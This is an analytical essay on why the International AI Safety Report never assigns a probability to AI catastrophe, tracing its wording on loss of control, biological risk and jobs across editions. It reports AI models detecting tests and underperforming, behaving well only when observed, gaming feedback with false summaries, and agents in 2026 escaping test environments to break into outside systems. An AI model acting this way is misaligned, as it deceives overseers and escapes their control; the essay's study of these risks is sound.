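# Why the International AI Safety Report gives no probability of AI catastrophe

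## The report series and what assigning a probability would mean

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. A group of researchers writes the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. About 30 governments and a few international organisations nominate the panel's members. The series so far consists of an Interim Report (May 2024) and two full editions, called here the 2025 Report (January 2025) and the 2026 Report (February 2026).

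The glossary of the Interim Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), defines AI risks as a combination of the probability that developing or deploying AI leads to harm and the severity of that harm. Both later editions kept the definition almost unchanged. The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shortens it to "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm" and states that governments began the series so that institutions could act in proportion to how severe and how likely the risks are. Yet no edition gives a probability for the gravest risks it covers, such as people losing control of AI systems, although the glossary would lead a reader to expect one. The reports instead describe how experts disagree.

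Risk estimates depend heavily on probability. Suppose two analysts agree on how bad an outcome would be, but one puts its chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10. The glossary does not specify how to combine probability and severity, but if the analysts use the common method of multiplying them, their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100.

### The Bletchley mandate and the editions

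The summit's chair set out the mandate on 2 November 2023 in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The European Union and the 29 countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The writers were to summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material or recommending policies or regulation.

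The restriction on new material may explain why the Report contains no probability estimate of its own. If the writers had run an expert elicitation, a structured method of collecting probability judgements from experts, they would arguably have broken the restriction. But they could have reported figures that other researchers had already gathered, so the restriction does not explain why they did not adopt somebody else's estimate.

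| Edition | Date | Experts | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | over 100 | India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 |

The counts include panel members and advisers as well as writers. For the 2025 Report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rounds the 96 up to 100. According to the same page, the UK will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the series.

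Between the two full editions, the writers issued two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates the later one, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November. The 2026 Report followed on 3 February, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). As of early December 2026, public sources show no further Key Update and no announcement of a third full Report. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office. Both full editions came out within weeks of a summit, so a third might come out around the Geneva summit, but that is a guess from the pattern.

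Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so that body is easy to confuse with this one. The panel released its own preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The series has also narrowed its scope in a way that makes the missing probabilities more noticeable. The 2025 Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate topics and concentrated on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They did so because of what they call the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must choose between acting early on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. They considered this choice hardest where the evidence is weakest. They noted that the evidence on risks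 that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

### What a probability would have to be about

Nobody can estimate the probability of humanity losing control of AI by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Any figure for such an event is therefore largely a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen. Someone whose subjective probability is 0.1 should be willing to pay roughly £10 for a ticket that returns £100 if the event occurs, ignoring the problem of collecting the money after a catastrophe. One event can hardly prove such a number wrong, but over many forecasts others can check whether the things a person rates at 10% happen about one time in ten.

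A forecaster has to define an event before assigning it a probability, and the Report defines some of the relevant terms more clearly than others. It is clearest on general-purpose AI. The Interim Report distinguishes the model, such as GPT-4, from the system that people use, such as the ChatGPT app built around it, and covers both. It excludes "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, and leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other forums. It also warns against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that would match or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A probability limited to this scope would cover less than many people mean by an AI catastrophe.

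None of the three glossaries has an entry for "catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". "Catastrophic risk" ordinarily means the chance of harm to whole societies, with very large numbers of deaths and, at the extreme, human extinction. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, listed large-scale unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism, and humanity losing control of AI systems as examples of what the worst outcomes could bring. A forecaster would need different evidence for each, and many people who would call loss of control a catastrophe would hesitate to call large-scale unemployment one.

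The reports do define loss of control, but the definition changed after the first edition. The 2024 edition described a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they are clearly doing harm. Editions since 2025 describe one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Taken literally, the later wording covers a single runaway system, while the earlier wording seems to require that society as a whole has lost control. The 2026 glossary adds "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. A person could give these three events quite different probabilities without being inconsistent.

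Nor does losing control amount to catastrophe. In the Interim Report Bengio and the writing group pointed out that computer viruses have long spread in ways that are nearly impossible to reverse, and the internet has not collapsed. The probability of a catastrophe that comes about through loss of control is thus a product of two terms:

P(loss of control and catastrophe) = P(loss of control) × P(catastrophe, given loss of control)

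To use invented figures, someone who puts the first term at 20% and the second at 10% gets 2%. An expert who calls loss of control likely is therefore not necessarily saying that catastrophe is likely. A figure for AI catastrophe in general would need further terms for other routes, such as a biological attack in which AI helped the attackers.

A probability of catastrophe also needs a stated period and stated conditions. The probability over the next five years differs from the probability over the century. The Interim Report traces much of the disagreement among experts to their different expectations about which steps society will take to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance in the meantime. Two experts could agree on every technical point and still give different numbers because only one expects governments to step in. To compare their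 figures, a reader would need to know whether each expert assumed that present policy would continue or tried to predict future policy.

### Four ways to state a likelihood

Once the event is fixed, there are several ways to express how likely it is, and they do not all require the same precision.

A *single number*, such as "a 5% chance by 2050", is the most exact form. Readers can use it directly in a calculation, and later forecasters can compare their own numbers with it. But it does not show how the forecasters arrived at it. If half of a group believes the chance is 1% and the other half believes it is 40%, the average is 20.5%, which nobody in the group believes.

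A *range*, such as "between 1% and 20%", shows that the answer is uncertain. The person who gives it has to explain what it means, because it could represent one forecaster's doubt about their own estimate, the spread of estimates across a group, or that spread without its extremes.

A *word on a defined likelihood scale* stands for a stated range of probabilities. The writers publish a table that defines "unlikely", for example, as a probability between 10% and 30%, and they use the word only in that sense. Without such a table, readers supply their own numbers, which can differ from one reader to another.

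The remaining way is to *describe who believes what*, saying, for example, that some experts think an outcome improbable and others expect it. This preserves disagreement that an average would erase, and the writers don't have to decide who is right. But it doesn't tell the reader how many people hold each opinion or how good their reasons are.

The Report relies on this last way when it discusses catastrophe. On loss of control within the next several years, the 2025 Report says that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and that others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be severe. "Some" doesn't specify how many people hold each view, and no edition's glossary defines "likely", so readers cannot convert the sentence into even rough numbers.

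The reports do give figures elsewhere. The Interim Report projected that, if trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the largest published in 2023. That range extended a measured trend. On the labour market, where the evidence was weaker, the Interim Report described opinion instead, reporting that economists regarded a dramatic collapse in the demand for human work as a relatively fringe scenario. The 2026 Report goes further and includes capability forecasts, which are numerical predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given date. Bengio and colleagues developed them with the Forecasting Research Institute. These forecasts are not probabilities of harm, but they show that the series does not simply avoid numerical predictions.

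### Whether anyone decided against a number

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February 2024, sets out the principles and procedures for the series. A rule against giving probabilities would most likely appear there, but the document contains no rule for or against them. Two of its principles are relevant. One is that the writers should state clearly where experts agree, acknowledge where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively. The other is neutrality on policy. A description of who believes what would satisfy the first principle, but so would a table of published estimates with the reasons behind each, or a range with an explanation of its width. The second principle does not rule out a number, since a person can say how likely an event is without saying what anyone should do about it.

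The procedures in that document applied only to the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and the document called for a review before any further edition. No revised text seems to be public. The change log in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the notice that accompanies the principles, runs to July 2025 and records only an updated list of panel members. It is therefore uncertain which rules apply to the 2026 Report.

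Three editions of the report give no probability of catastrophe, but calling this a "decision" goes further than the published record supports. The chair, who had the final say on wording, may have ruled numbers out in a meeting or in comments on a draft. Or nobody may ever have formally raised the question, and writers summarising a divided literature may have arrived at the same kind of sentence each time. The documents are compatible with either account. "Choice" is fair, since the writers could have written something else, as long as the word is not taken to imply a recorded vote or an official reason.

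## How each edition worded the likelihood of catastrophe

No edition gives a probability for loss of control, but the wording about its likelihood has changed since 2024. The table shows each publication's main phrases, first for future loss of control and then for the systems that existed at the time.

| Publication | Future loss of control | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | "implausible", "likely" or "low-likelihood", depending on the expert | "no significant loss of control risk" |
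| 2025 Report, January 2025 | "implausible", "likely" or "modest-likelihood", depending on the expert | "insufficient to create any meaningful risk" |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | no statement of likelihood | deceptive abilities "not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm", according to some research |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | no statement of likelihood | no statement |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | likelihood "uncertain", in the passage for policymakers | "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |

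### The Interim Report: "low-likelihood"

The Interim Report's section on loss of control divides experts into three groups. Some found the scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and some saw them as "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity".

These labels mix judgements about likelihood with other judgements. "Implausible" can mean that the probability is tiny or that the scenario is incoherent. The third label combines a judgement about likelihood with one about what deserves attention. Two experts could both put the chance at 1% and still choose different labels, because only one of them thinks a 1% chance of something terrible is worth preparing for.

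The wording also varies within the edition. According to the executive summary, researchers debate the likelihood of loss of control, large-scale job losses, and AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks. The body calls the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and attributes the view that the risk deserves consideration to "a subset of researchers". That phrase suggests a minority, whereas the sentence about the three camps doesn't indicate their relative sizes. The conclusion covers large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control in a single sentence, which says there is "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are", or about when they might occur. This tells the reader little about any of them, because "no consensus" could describe either an even split or a disagreement in which nine in ten experts share a view.

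Bengio and the writing group said the disagreement persists because there is no agreed method for assessing the likelihood. They were much firmer about the AI systems of the day, writing that the risk of losing control "appears negligible". This is their own strong judgement of likelihood, although they gave no number.

### The 2025 Report: "modest-likelihood"

Eight months later, Bengio and the writing group kept the three camps but changed the word for how likely the third camp thought loss of control was from "low" to "modest". Its members now saw it as "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high potential ...". Neither edition's loss-of-control section gives a percentage for either word. In ordinary English, though, a modest chance is probably somewhat larger than a low one, and a policymaker who compared the two editions could reasonably conclude that this middle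 camp had become more worried.

The writers did not mention the change of adjective in the foreword or in the loss-of-control section's passage on developments since May 2024. The foreword does list other differences from the Interim Report, including more rigour, a new discussion of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and a different structure. In the same edition, Bengio and the writing group did explain a similar change for biological risk. One AI company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium" because of experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access.

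The most natural explanation for "modest" is new evidence. The writers recorded some growth in relevant capabilities, notably in tests of OpenAI's o1 model, and experts may have become more concerned. But the definition of loss of control also became broader in 2025. A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it contains, so the same expert could have called the likelihood of the narrower event "low" and that of the broader one "modest" without changing their mind. Or an editor may have wanted to separate the third camp more clearly from the first, since "low-likelihood" and "implausible" overlap.

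The 2025 executive summary also added a time limit, "within the next several years", but this cannot explain the change. A shorter period can only make an event less likely, which on its own would justify a weaker word.

It is hard to choose between these explanations because neither edition cites a source for the sentence about the three camps. Readers therefore have no survey to check for a rise in the third camp's estimates. On this evidence, the change from "low" to "modest" is a change of wording and does not show a measured shift in expert opinion.

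The 2025 Report is also inconsistent about the time period and the type of event. The executive summary gives three opinions on how likely loss of control is within the next several years. The key points that open the section on loss of control give the same three opinions without a time period. The main text applies them to "active" loss of control in the next several years, meaning cases in which an AI system itself behaves in ways that undermine human control. This excludes passive loss of control. Someone could easily think that loss of control is likely eventually, but that an active case in the next several years is implausible.

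The key findings at the front of the edition describe a different disagreement, about timing. Some experts "think that such risks are decades away", while others think that AI "could lead to societal-scale harm within the next few years". The sentence again covers several risks: labour market disruption, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A person can hold both opinions, believing that serious harm will most probably come decades from now, if at all, and also that it could come within a few years, because "could" only requires a probability above zero.

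### Two factors behind the likelihood

The 2025 Report has one passage that goes further than sorting opinions. Bengio and the writing group wrote that the likelihood of active loss of control within a given period depends mainly on two factors. One is whether AI systems will develop capabilities that would let them undermine human control. The other is whether some systems would actually use those capabilities in that way. The writers did not put this into an equation, but it translates readily:

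P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(use, given capability)

The equation assumes that a system without the capabilities cannot take control, and that a system that has and uses them succeeds. The second term has to be conditional on the first because it concerns how a highly capable future system would behave, which may have little to do with how present systems behave.

For the *capability* factor, the report listed ten abilities that researchers had proposed as relevant, including acting autonomously, deceiving people, evading oversight, carrying out cyberattacks and self-replicating. Nobody knows which combination would be enough. A system would need less ability to do damage if it had access to critical infrastructure, and more if safeguards improved.

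Even so, the writers gave a conditional judgement. If AI progress over the next several years is extremely rapid, they considered it "impossible to rule out" that AI will develop sufficient capabilities in that time. If progress is slower than that, they considered it "unlikely". They attributed this to no camp of experts, so it reads as their own assessment. In probability terms, it splits the first factor into two cases:

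P(capability) = P(extremely rapid progress) × P(capability, given extremely rapid progress) + P(slower progress) × P(capability, given slower progress)

The report's "unlikely" applies to the last term. "Impossible to rule out" applies to the capability term in the first case, and it means only that the probability is above zero. The report does not estimate how likely extremely rapid progress is, but says that the evidence and expert opinion are compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The earlier Interim Report described a similar split among experts, with some considering a slowdown "by far most likely" and others considering extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

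The conditional judgement is more informative than it may look, because it limits what a consistent person can believe. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "likely" means more than 50%. Take an expert who accepts the writers' judgement and also considers active loss of control likely within several years. Suppose this expert is certain that extremely rapid progress would bring the capabilities, and equally certain that some AI system would use them. If *q* is the probability of extremely rapid progress, the expert needs

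*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2 > 0.5

which means that *q* must be above 37.5%. That is the most favourable case. If the expert puts the probability of use at 70% instead of 100%, *q* must be above about 64%. If the probability of use is only 50%, no value of *q* is high enough. So an expert in the "likely" camp must either expect very fast progress with considerable confidence or reject the writers' conditional judgement. An expert in the "implausible" camp has more freedom. They might expect slow progress, or they might expect fast progress and think that AI systems would hardly ever turn their capabilities against human control.

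New evidence about the pace of progress should therefore change the estimate. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, but before the edition came out, OpenAI published early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even accelerate, and that readers should bear the gain in capabilities in mind when reading the risk assessments. Such evidence raises *q* in the equation, but the sentence about the three camps did not change.

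The International AI Safety Report gave no comparable judgement for the *use* factor. It described two ways in which a system might come to undermine control. First, a person might instruct it to, because they want to do harm or believe that humanity should make way for superior machines. The report found little evidence about how many people would want this. Second, the system might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with what its developers and users intend. The report found evidence both for and against this possibility.

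Faulty feedback during training is one cause of misalignment. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, some with invented quotations. More capable systems may learn more ways to get good ratings for bad output. But training on human feedback has also greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and AI tools can already help people give better feedback.

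Another cause is that a system may learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place, so the system learned to go to that place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it. Giving a system more varied examples usually reduces such errors. But a system that can tell when people are observing it might learn to behave well only then, and the International AI Safety Report found that the evidence did not yet show how likely this would be in practice.

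Some researchers also argue mathematically that a sufficiently capable system would do better at most goals by evading its overseer, because an overseer might interfere with almost any goal. Bengio and the writing group explained that the share of possible goals that lead to such behaviour is not an estimate of P(use, given capability). Some of the key models falsely assume, for simplicity, that all the ways a system could generalise from its training are equally likely, so the share of possible goals that are dangerous is a poor guide to the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

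The two-factor passage gives only part of an estimate. On capabilities, it makes a qualitative judgement for one case and states only a possibility for the other. On use, it says only that the evidence is mixed. The report could have stated a likelihood for each combination of assumptions, as many scientific assessments do when the assumptions are disputed. But any figure for use, the second factor, would have had very little evidence behind it.

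### The Key Updates and the 2026 Report

The first Key Update, in October 2025, discusses a narrower finding instead of grouping experts by their views on loss of control. A few studies had shown that AI models can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour, for example by underperforming. The Key Update says this could raise the risk of losing control of AI systems after release, but not by how much or from what starting level. It adds that there is "significant uncertainty about how likely such behavioural patterns will be" in real use. This uncertainty concerns one part of the second factor rather than loss of control as a whole.

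The same publication does give a numerical likelihood. Bengio and the writing group repeated a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient by 2027, and they gave the range for that phrase as 95–100%. So they were willing to repeat another body's probability for a harmful development. But this was an easy case because, unlike with loss of control, the forecast looked only about two years ahead, a government agency stood behind it, and AI companies were already reporting that criminals and state-linked groups used their models.

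In November the UK government published the second Key Update, which deals with safeguards and gives no likelihood for loss of control. Its figures are mostly measurements. For example, attackers who have ten attempts to get malicious instructions past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time. The Key Update also said that AI companies lacked clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk. Their safety frameworks often left the acceptable level implicit, so readers had to infer it from the companies' precautions.

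The 2026 Report's executive summary no longer mentions the three camps in its paragraph on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also wrote that models had become better at telling tests from real use. In the section on loss of control, they told policymakers to prepare for "a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". The corresponding phrase in 2025 was "unusually ambiguous".

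The 2025 summary said that some experts consider loss of control likely within several years and that others consider it implausible. The 2026 paragraph omits both opinions and describes the likelihood as uncertain. Both wordings can describe the same situation, but the newer one is calmer and arguably less informative, because it doesn't show how far apart the experts are. The 2026 summary still reports opposing views among economists, some of whom expect new jobs to offset the losses while others expect much lower employment and wages.

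The 2026 section also adds to the two-factor analysis. Even if AI systems develop the relevant capabilities and a tendency to misuse them, Bengio and colleagues wrote, the likelihood and severity of loss of control "depend heavily on where and how those systems are deployed". They named three features of the setting: how critical the processes are that the system deals with, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A system that can use cloud computing services might create new computing resources for itself or copy its own model out of the company's hands. A customer service chatbot has no such opportunities. In 2025 the setting had been a qualification to the capability factor. Treated as a factor of its own, it gives

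P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(misuse, given capability) × P(the setting allows it, given both)

The last term depends on decisions by companies and governments about where to use AI and what to let it do. Bengio and colleagues noted that economic and strategic pressure will influence those decisions, and that companies may be tempted to spend less on safeguards. Estimating the whole product therefore requires forecasting human conduct as well as technology. Bengio and colleagues gave no likelihood for any of the three terms. They listed several gaps in the evidence, including a lack of detailed threat modelling and of "uncertainty estimation" for the relevant capabilities and tendencies, the kind of work a probability would require.

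### Agreement about existing systems

All three full editions are firm that the AI systems of their time lacked the capabilities to pose a significant risk of loss of control. In 2024, Bengio and the writing group reported "broad agreement" on this point. In 2025, they wrote that "experts agree" that existing capabilities were "insufficient to create any meaningful risk of active loss of control". In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues no longer cited this agreement and stated the lack of capability as a fact.

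Yet the evidence for this statement had weakened in one respect. Researchers establish what a model cannot do largely by testing it. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". If so, a model's failure to show a capability in a test is less reassuring than it was in 2024. The writers put the two statements side by side without lowering their confidence in the first.

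The statement is also out of date, because it rests on evidence published before December 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got out of test environments and broke into outside computer systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI has since issued a brief on what happened.

The 2026 Report counts a situation as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. A break-in by agents that people can still shut down does not meet that condition, so these incidents do not contradict the Report by showing that AI had become capable of loss of control in its sense. They are still relevant to the reason for the Report's reassurance, because agents that break out of a test and into other systems have shown at least some of the ten abilities on the 2025 list, above all autonomous action and cyberattacks. The break-ins do not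 show that the agents could stay out of reach once people tried to stop them. The statement that "current systems lack the capabilities" is a judgement about the models of late 2025, and applying it to the agents of December 2026 would require fresh evidence.

### Biological weapons and jobs

The wording on biological weapons changed in a different way. The Interim Report's executive summary found "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk", though it considered future large-scale threats hard to rule out. The 2025 summary reports the experiments that led one company to raise its assessment of the risk to "medium". In October 2025, Bengio and the writing group wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but cautioned that the evidence was "limited and contested". One study had found that language models outperformed 94% of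 the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards. According to Bengio and the writing group, Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that its Claude 4 Opus model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI was in much the same position with GPT-5. The 2026 executive summary describes such decisions in general terms, saying that the developers "could not exclude the possibility" that their models might help novices make biological weapons.

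Over two years, the emphasis moved from a lack of evidence that the models were dangerous to a lack of evidence that they were safe. Both "no strong evidence" and "could not exclude" are compatible with a wide range of probabilities, although the second sounds more alarming. A tester who cannot exclude something may think its probability is 2% or 40%. A company that has decided in advance to add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability can act on "could not exclude" without a probability, but the phrase gives other readers no upper limit on the risk.

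For AI's help to a novice to end in catastrophe, someone would also have to want to carry out an attack, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. The 2025 report notes that real attempts still required substantial additional resources and expertise, and that the risk was difficult to assess fully because much of the relevant research is classified. The 2026 summary adds that it remains hard to judge how much material barriers still constrain attackers. Even a precise probability that AI can help novices would therefore have to be multiplied by the probabilities of the other steps to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe.

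The Interim Report and the 2025 Report describe camps of economists much as they describe camps of AI experts, but with more detail about numbers and dates, because the writers had more evidence about jobs. In 2024, Bengio and the writing group reported that "many" economists expected modest effects on the wider economy over the next decade, while "some" expected substantial effects within five to ten years. They also described the view that demand for labour would collapse as fringe, but their sentence about the three camps on loss of control doesn't describe any of them that way.

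The 2026 Report adds measurements, citing studies from the United States and Denmark that found no link between AI and overall employment, and several others that found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. One study found that, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on an online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The wording of the executive summary also changed. In 2024 and 2025, AI had "the potential to automate a very wide range of tasks", while in 2026 it "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". Here Bengio and colleagues used a likelihood word in a forecast of their own, without attributing it to any camp.

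In 2026, the writers still did not predict how many people would lose their jobs, and economists still disagreed mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. But the comparison with loss of control suggests that the writers had no general objection to judging likelihoods themselves. They did so when they had data or when the experts agreed. Otherwise, they described opinions or called the matter uncertain.

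### What the wording leaves out

The sentence about the three camps is useful to a policymaker who has heard only one side. It shows that experts have neither dismissed loss of control nor agreed that its probability is high, and that some who doubt it will happen still want to prepare for it because of the possible harm.

The sentence about expert opinion does not give the number of experts who hold each view. It would be accurate if 45 experts in 100 considered loss of control implausible, 45 considered it likely and 10 were in between, and equally accurate if the figures were 5, 5 and 90. It is also unclear whether "experts" means contributors to the Report, AI researchers in general or the smaller group that studies the risk. The closest thing to a count is a reference to several hundred researchers and developers who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should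 be a global priority. The 2024 edition pointed out that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, while the 2025 edition said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. A signature shows that a person considers the risk important, but someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed.

No glossary defines "likely" either. The editions use the word, or its opposite, for loss of control, the arrival of dangerous capabilities and the automation of office work, and readers can't be sure it means the same thing each time. A definition could be as short as the range in the cyber agency's "almost certainly (95–100%)".

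Finally, "the next several years" could mean three years or seven, a considerable difference for a policymaker. If the yearly risk is constant, a 20% chance over three years is about 7% a year, while the same chance over seven years is about 3% a year. The vagueness also makes the opinions hard to check later. If nobody has lost control of an AI system by January 2028, an expert who said "likely" in January 2025 can reply that several years have not yet passed.

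## Who controlled the wording, and what political pressure they faced

The UK government's principles and procedures of February 2024 gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the Report's scope, choice of writers and content, "including wording in the final version". He could therefore have kept "low-likelihood" when the writers changed it to "modest-likelihood" between the first two editions. Governments could nominate advisers and comment through them, but they had no vote on the text.

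Any explanation of why the report gives no probability must therefore start with Bengio and the people he appointed. Political pressure could still have reached them through the Expert Advisory Panel, through the UK officials who supported the work, or through their own guesses about what governments would accept.

### The drafting procedure

For the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, the procedure ran as follows:

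1. Bengio appointed the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat, which consisted mainly of UK officials, advised him on the choice of writers.
2. The writers produced drafts, and the panel commented on them. The panel had to meet at least twice for each edition, with Bengio chairing.
3. The secretariat collected the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It also advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policymakers.
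4. If panel members disagreed about the content, Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring them to a consensus. If that failed, Bengio decided.
5. Panel members received a near-final version. Those who still disagreed could have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

UK officials had their best chance to affect the wording in step 3, because sorting several dozen sets of comments gave them some influence over which ones the writers noticed. But no public record shows officials changing a statement about likelihood. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, described the secretariat's job as delivery only on The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), released a week after that edition. He said that Bengio's research institute, Mila, held the writers' contracts, and that the writing team and ultimately Bengio decided the content.

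Two of the nine principles, which are numbered 3 to 11 in the document, directly affected how the writers could describe the likelihood of a catastrophe. Principle 8 requires them to report agreement and disagreement, including "where and why" the "wider expert community" disagrees. That community includes people who did not contribute to the report, so even if Bengio, the writers and the whole panel had privately settled on 5%, they would still have had to report that other researchers thought the figure far too high or far too low.

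Principle 8 therefore discourages a single estimate by the writers, which would have taken a side in a debate they were supposed to describe, more than it discourages reporting the spread of other people's estimates. That spread would have described the debate more exactly than the sentence about the three camps does. Under the principle, the writers should also explain the "why" of a disagreement. On loss of control, the Report explains the "why" better than the "where", because it doesn't count the experts on each side.

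Principle 11 bars policy recommendations, not probabilities. A figure such as 10% for a global catastrophe would still have sounded like a demand for action, and a cautious chair might have left it out for that reason. But the writers didn't read Principle 11 so strictly elsewhere. In the conclusion of the Interim Report, Bengio and the writing group wrote that the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, which is closer to a recommendation than a probability would have been.

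### How much consensus the Report needed

The Report's procedure aimed for consensus but didn't require it, because Bengio could overrule any or all of the panel members. People often describe the Report as a consensus document, and its sponsors encouraged this. The UK government introduced the panel in a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024), and wrote that the members would work "to build a broad consensus".

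The contributors wrote in both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks.

The Report is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. According to the same press release, the IPCC was one of the models for the Report's principles. At the AI summit in India, Clare said that the Report was "kind of trying to be like the IPCC report" for AI (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026).

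The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC's reports have a similar purpose but are approved very differently. Scientists write the long chapters of an IPCC report. Government delegates then go through its summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, and approve each sentence by consensus. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, but a determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours and often gets it weakened.

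No government could veto the wording of the International AI Safety Report. If Bengio had insisted on including a probability of catastrophe and the American, Chinese and French nominees had all objected, the procedure would have allowed him to publish the number alongside their objections. A need for unanimous approval therefore cannot explain why the number is missing.

The IPCC gives governments much more control over the text than the International AI Safety Report does, yet its reports express likelihoods on a defined scale. This also counts against the broader explanation that governments will not accept probabilities in a scientific assessment. Climate scientists have far more data behind their numbers, so the comparison shows only that an assessment can have both government approval and stated probabilities.

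Designers of such bodies face a trade-off between independence and political support. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* lies between the two models. It would let a council revise the language of the UN panel's annual report if two-thirds of the members backed each amendment, and let dissenters add footnotes. The stated reason is political buy-in. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, argued that even a purely scientist-led process could end up with diluted content on AI risks if it ran under the UN. They wanted independent scientists to keep producing a separate annual assessment of advanced AI, much like the one Bengio chairs.

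The writers' independence also had a drawback. Governments agree to the probabilities in an IPCC summary when they approve it, but a probability in the International AI Safety Report would have been the judgment of Bengio and his writers. Any government that disliked the figure could have truthfully said that it had never agreed to it. Bengio may have thought that such a number would do little good, though no document shows that he considered this.

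### Ireland's two dissents

The Interim Report ends with a page of "differing views". One of the panel's 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe, used it. He was Ireland's nominee and worked at the time for Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

In one note, Seoighe called the general tone of the edition "excessively negative". He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as open, but he worried that the language could leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", and that policymakers would therefore take the Report less seriously.

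He also asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to consider regulation alongside technical solutions. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

Neither note mentions probabilities, but the complaint about tone is the only printed evidence that a government's nominee wanted the risks to sound less grim. It is hard to say whether that was a reason to give a number or to leave one out. A figure of 2% might have sounded more reassuring than the statement that some experts consider loss of control likely, while 30% would have sounded much worse. Seoighe's worry that readers would think nothing could be done is an argument against a single forecast that ignores policy. It applies less to a pair of figures, one assuming that governments act and one assuming that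 they don't.

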